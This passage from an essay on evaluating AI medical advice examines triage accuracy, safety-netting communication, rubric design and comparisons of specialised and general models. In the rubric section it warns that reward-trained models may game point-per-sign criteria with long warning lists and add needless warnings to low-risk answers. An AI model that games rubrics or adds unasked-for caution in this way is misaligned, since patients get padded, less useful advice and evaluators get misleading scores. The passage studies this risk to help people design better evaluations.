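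Needless referral has drawbacks even when it protects some patients. In one study from the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice, but there were only ten such cases, so the figure is very uncertain. Across the review, over-triage ranged from 8% to 29% and under-triage from 2% to 17.2%. One study counted under-triage only when harm was possible, so the low end of the under-triage range may be too low.

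None of these tests confirms that rubric rewards cause over-triage. ChatGPT Health rated some of the most urgent cases too low and some of the least urgent too high, and the three models in the respiratory study did not lean strongly towards urgency. M2's emergency-referral score on HealthBench also leaves the question open because it includes no separate rate for needless referrals.

### What good safety-netting advice contains

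A patient who can safely stay at home still needs to know when it would no longer be safe. *Health care professionals’ communication of safety-netting advice to patients with musculoskeletal conditions*, a plan for a research review, lists the main components of this advice: how uncertain the diagnosis is, how the condition is likely to develop, and when and how to seek further care.

*Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* makes 15 recommendations. Doctors should offer an initial diagnosis, describe the expected course, and name the specific situations that should cause concern. They should explain any uncertainty and invite the patient to come back, even with the same symptom. Patients given self-care advice may otherwise fear that returning would waste the doctor's time.

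Parents reacted better when doctors described the most likely diagnosis and the alternatives than when doctors said only that they were unsure. A reply that ends with "I can't be certain" would meet a rubric criterion for admitting uncertainty, but would not tell the parent what to watch for.

The evidence for this is broad but mostly indirect. The review drew on 95 documents, including 64 research articles. More than half of those articles were qualitative studies, and only two were randomised trials. A panel of clinicians and patients helped refine the recommendations, which rest on consistent findings about what patients understand, accept and feel able to act on. The recommendations don't include an estimate of how many late diagnoses or deaths the advice prevents.

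Doctors often fall short of these recommendations. Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, coded 96 recorded calls between British general practitioners and their patients. The doctors gave safety-netting advice 93 times, across 58 of the calls. In 60 of those instances (64.5%), they didn't say how soon the patient should act. About a third of the advice was purely generic, such as "if it gets worse or doesn't improve, please come back".

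Edwards and colleagues counted advice as specific if it named a new symptom, such as coughing up blood, or gave a time, such as two weeks. Advice can therefore count as specific but omit information the patient needs, such as how urgently to come back after coughing up blood or which danger signs to watch for during a two-week wait.

Some patients also misremembered whether they had received the advice. Of 55 patients who had received it and answered the question, 38 correctly recalled receiving it. Of 35 who had not received it, 13 thought they had. Only four of the 96 calls included any written advice. A model's typed reply has an advantage because the patient can read it again.

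The calls came from 20 doctors, and most patients were white and over 50. The study measured what doctors said and what patients remembered, so it can't show whether specific advice led people to return sooner. Rubric writers could still use the distinction it provides.

### Criteria that can recognise specific advice

In a hypothetical case, a woman has a small patch of infected skin on her forearm and has just started antibiotic tablets. One model's reply is "See a doctor if it gets worse." Another model's reply ends with a generic list: "Seek help for chest pain, fever, confusion, severe headache or any new symptom."

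A third model explains the plan properly: "This is most likely a skin infection, but it may be deeper than it looks. It should start to settle within two or three days. If the redness is still spreading after 48 hours, ring the practice that day. If you start shivering, become confused or have severe pain, go to the emergency department immediately."

| Invented criterion | "If it gets worse" | Stock list | Specific advice |
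|---|---|---|---|
| Includes safety-netting advice | yes | yes | yes |
| Names at least one warning sign | no | yes | yes |
| Explains how the infection should develop | no | no | yes |
| Says to contact the practice the same day if redness is still spreading after 48 hours | no | no | yes |
| Says to go to the emergency department immediately for shivering, confusion or severe pain | no | no | yes |
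| Lists warning signs unrelated to a skin infection (negative weight) | no | yes | no |

The first criterion gives all three replies the same points, and the second gives the stock list as many points as the tailored advice. Only the last four criteria give the tailored advice more points than the list.

Those four criteria take more work to write because the writer has to know how the illness behaves. A judge model may also apply them too literally. A reply that says "after two days" instead of "after 48 hours" should still pass, and so should one that gives a different time limit a doctor would consider safe. The criterion could allow a range instead of an exact figure.

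Awarding a point for every warning sign would be a mistake, because the policy would learn to give long lists without putting the most important signs first. In the telephone study, the doctors gave just one sign or condition in 64.5% of instances and five or more in about one in ten. The review of safety-netting suggests dividing information into small pieces and starting with the most important.

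A rubric should also establish whether the case needs the advice. Edwards and colleagues explain in their earlier study of recorded consultations that clinicians agree the advice belongs in high-risk situations, such as when the diagnosis is uncertain or could lead to serious complications. If every rubric rewards it, a policy will add a paragraph of warnings even to answers about hay fever.

No published test seems to use the distinctions in *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* to score a language model's advice. The closest measurement in the triage studies is the keyword count by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, in which 60% of free answers made escalation conditional. In one such answer, the advice was to go immediately if the tightness returned within four hours, which gives a sign, a time and an action.

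However, that count can't be used as a safety-netting score. Conditional advice was even more common in the four emergency descriptions, at 34 of 48 replies, and some of those patients arguably needed to go to hospital at once. Advice to "go to hospital if it gets worse" can protect someone with a mild illness but delay care for someone already seriously ill. A useful test would therefore score the level of urgency first, and score the follow-up advice only for patients who can safely wait.

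### When real people use the advice

Good advice also has to be useful to someone who may leave out a symptom or misunderstand the answer. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the randomised trial in which simulated users did better than real ones. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or was in a control group that could use any source. All three were general models, and the trial did not test rubric training.

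Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

On their own, the models could nearly always name the condition, so most of that knowledge did not come through in their conversations with users. Better questioning might narrow that gap. But the models chose the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten even without a user involved, so improving that advice also requires better decisions about urgency. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better on their own, but that would not guarantee better results for their users.

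Ramaswamy and colleagues cite this trial to argue that their own test was lenient, because real users report too few symptoms and misapply correct advice. Their argument is plausible when a patient leaves out the important fact, but less certain when the model asks for it, which their prompt did not allow. Neither the trial nor the triage test shows how well a model would do if it questioned real people competently.

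Rubric rewards don't measure whether patients act on the advice. In one study in the systematic review of triage tools, 53% of patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere, recovered, or never needed hospital care. But a reward based only on the model's message would count all of those referrals as successes if they matched the rubric.

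Doctors don't always act on a model's advice either. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in real clinics, a language model checked what clinicians had recorded and raised alerts about possible errors. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 91.8% of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

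The trial found no evidence of a difference in several prescribing outcomes, including correct use of antibiotics. Its model advised clinicians instead of questioning patients, and the reported results don't establish that its developer trained it on rubrics. Still, the trial gives a reason not to assume that accurate advice changes care, even when a professional reads it.

### Specialised models against general ones

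Many people who seek such advice don't use a medical model. In *每天2000多万人在豆包上“看病”，大厂们的医疗Chatbots靠什么赢？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Baichuan's founder Wang Xiaochuan puts the number of health consultations on Doubao, a general chatbot, at more than 20 million a day.

The same article reports on a peer-reviewed comparison in *Nature Medicine* from June 2026. Specialised medical models did worse than leading general models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on medical knowledge, clinical judgement and simulations of real situations. General models also led in a smaller Chinese comparison of nine products, but only slightly, and the test had just 18 questions and answers.

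Doctors at several centres reached a similar verdict in a narrower field in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*. Without knowing which system had written each answer, they rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above two specialised systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, although Prof. Valmed is a certified medical device in the European Union. The researchers did not consider any of the three good enough for use without an expert.

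These results are evidence against assuming that models labelled as medical give better advice, but they provide little evidence about rubric rewards, because a specialised system may have learned from textbooks, imitated doctors or just searched a medical library. Yicai doesn't identify the specialised models in the *Nature Medicine* study or describe their training. Baichuan's own figures put M3 slightly ahead of GPT-5.2-High on HealthBench, but readers can't tell from the article whether the study included M3.

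The starting model is another likely reason for the difference. Zhang Chao, founder of the Chinese medical AI company Zuoshou Yisheng, says in the article that most specialised models begin as open general models that are weaker than the best closed ones, and that further medical training often makes them worse. He offers no measurements and is promoting a different kind of medical product. Still, a specialised model could lose to GPT-5.2 even if medical training improved it a great deal, because it started out weaker.

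To separate the two, researchers need to compare the same model before and after rubric training. Google did this for ResidencyRL, but with its own model and mostly its own tests. An independent team could compare Doctor-R1 with Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, since both are free to download. The team could test them on the 60 triage descriptions that Ramaswamy and colleagues published. It would need to script patients' answers so that the models could ask questions, and count needless referrals as carefully as missed emergencies.
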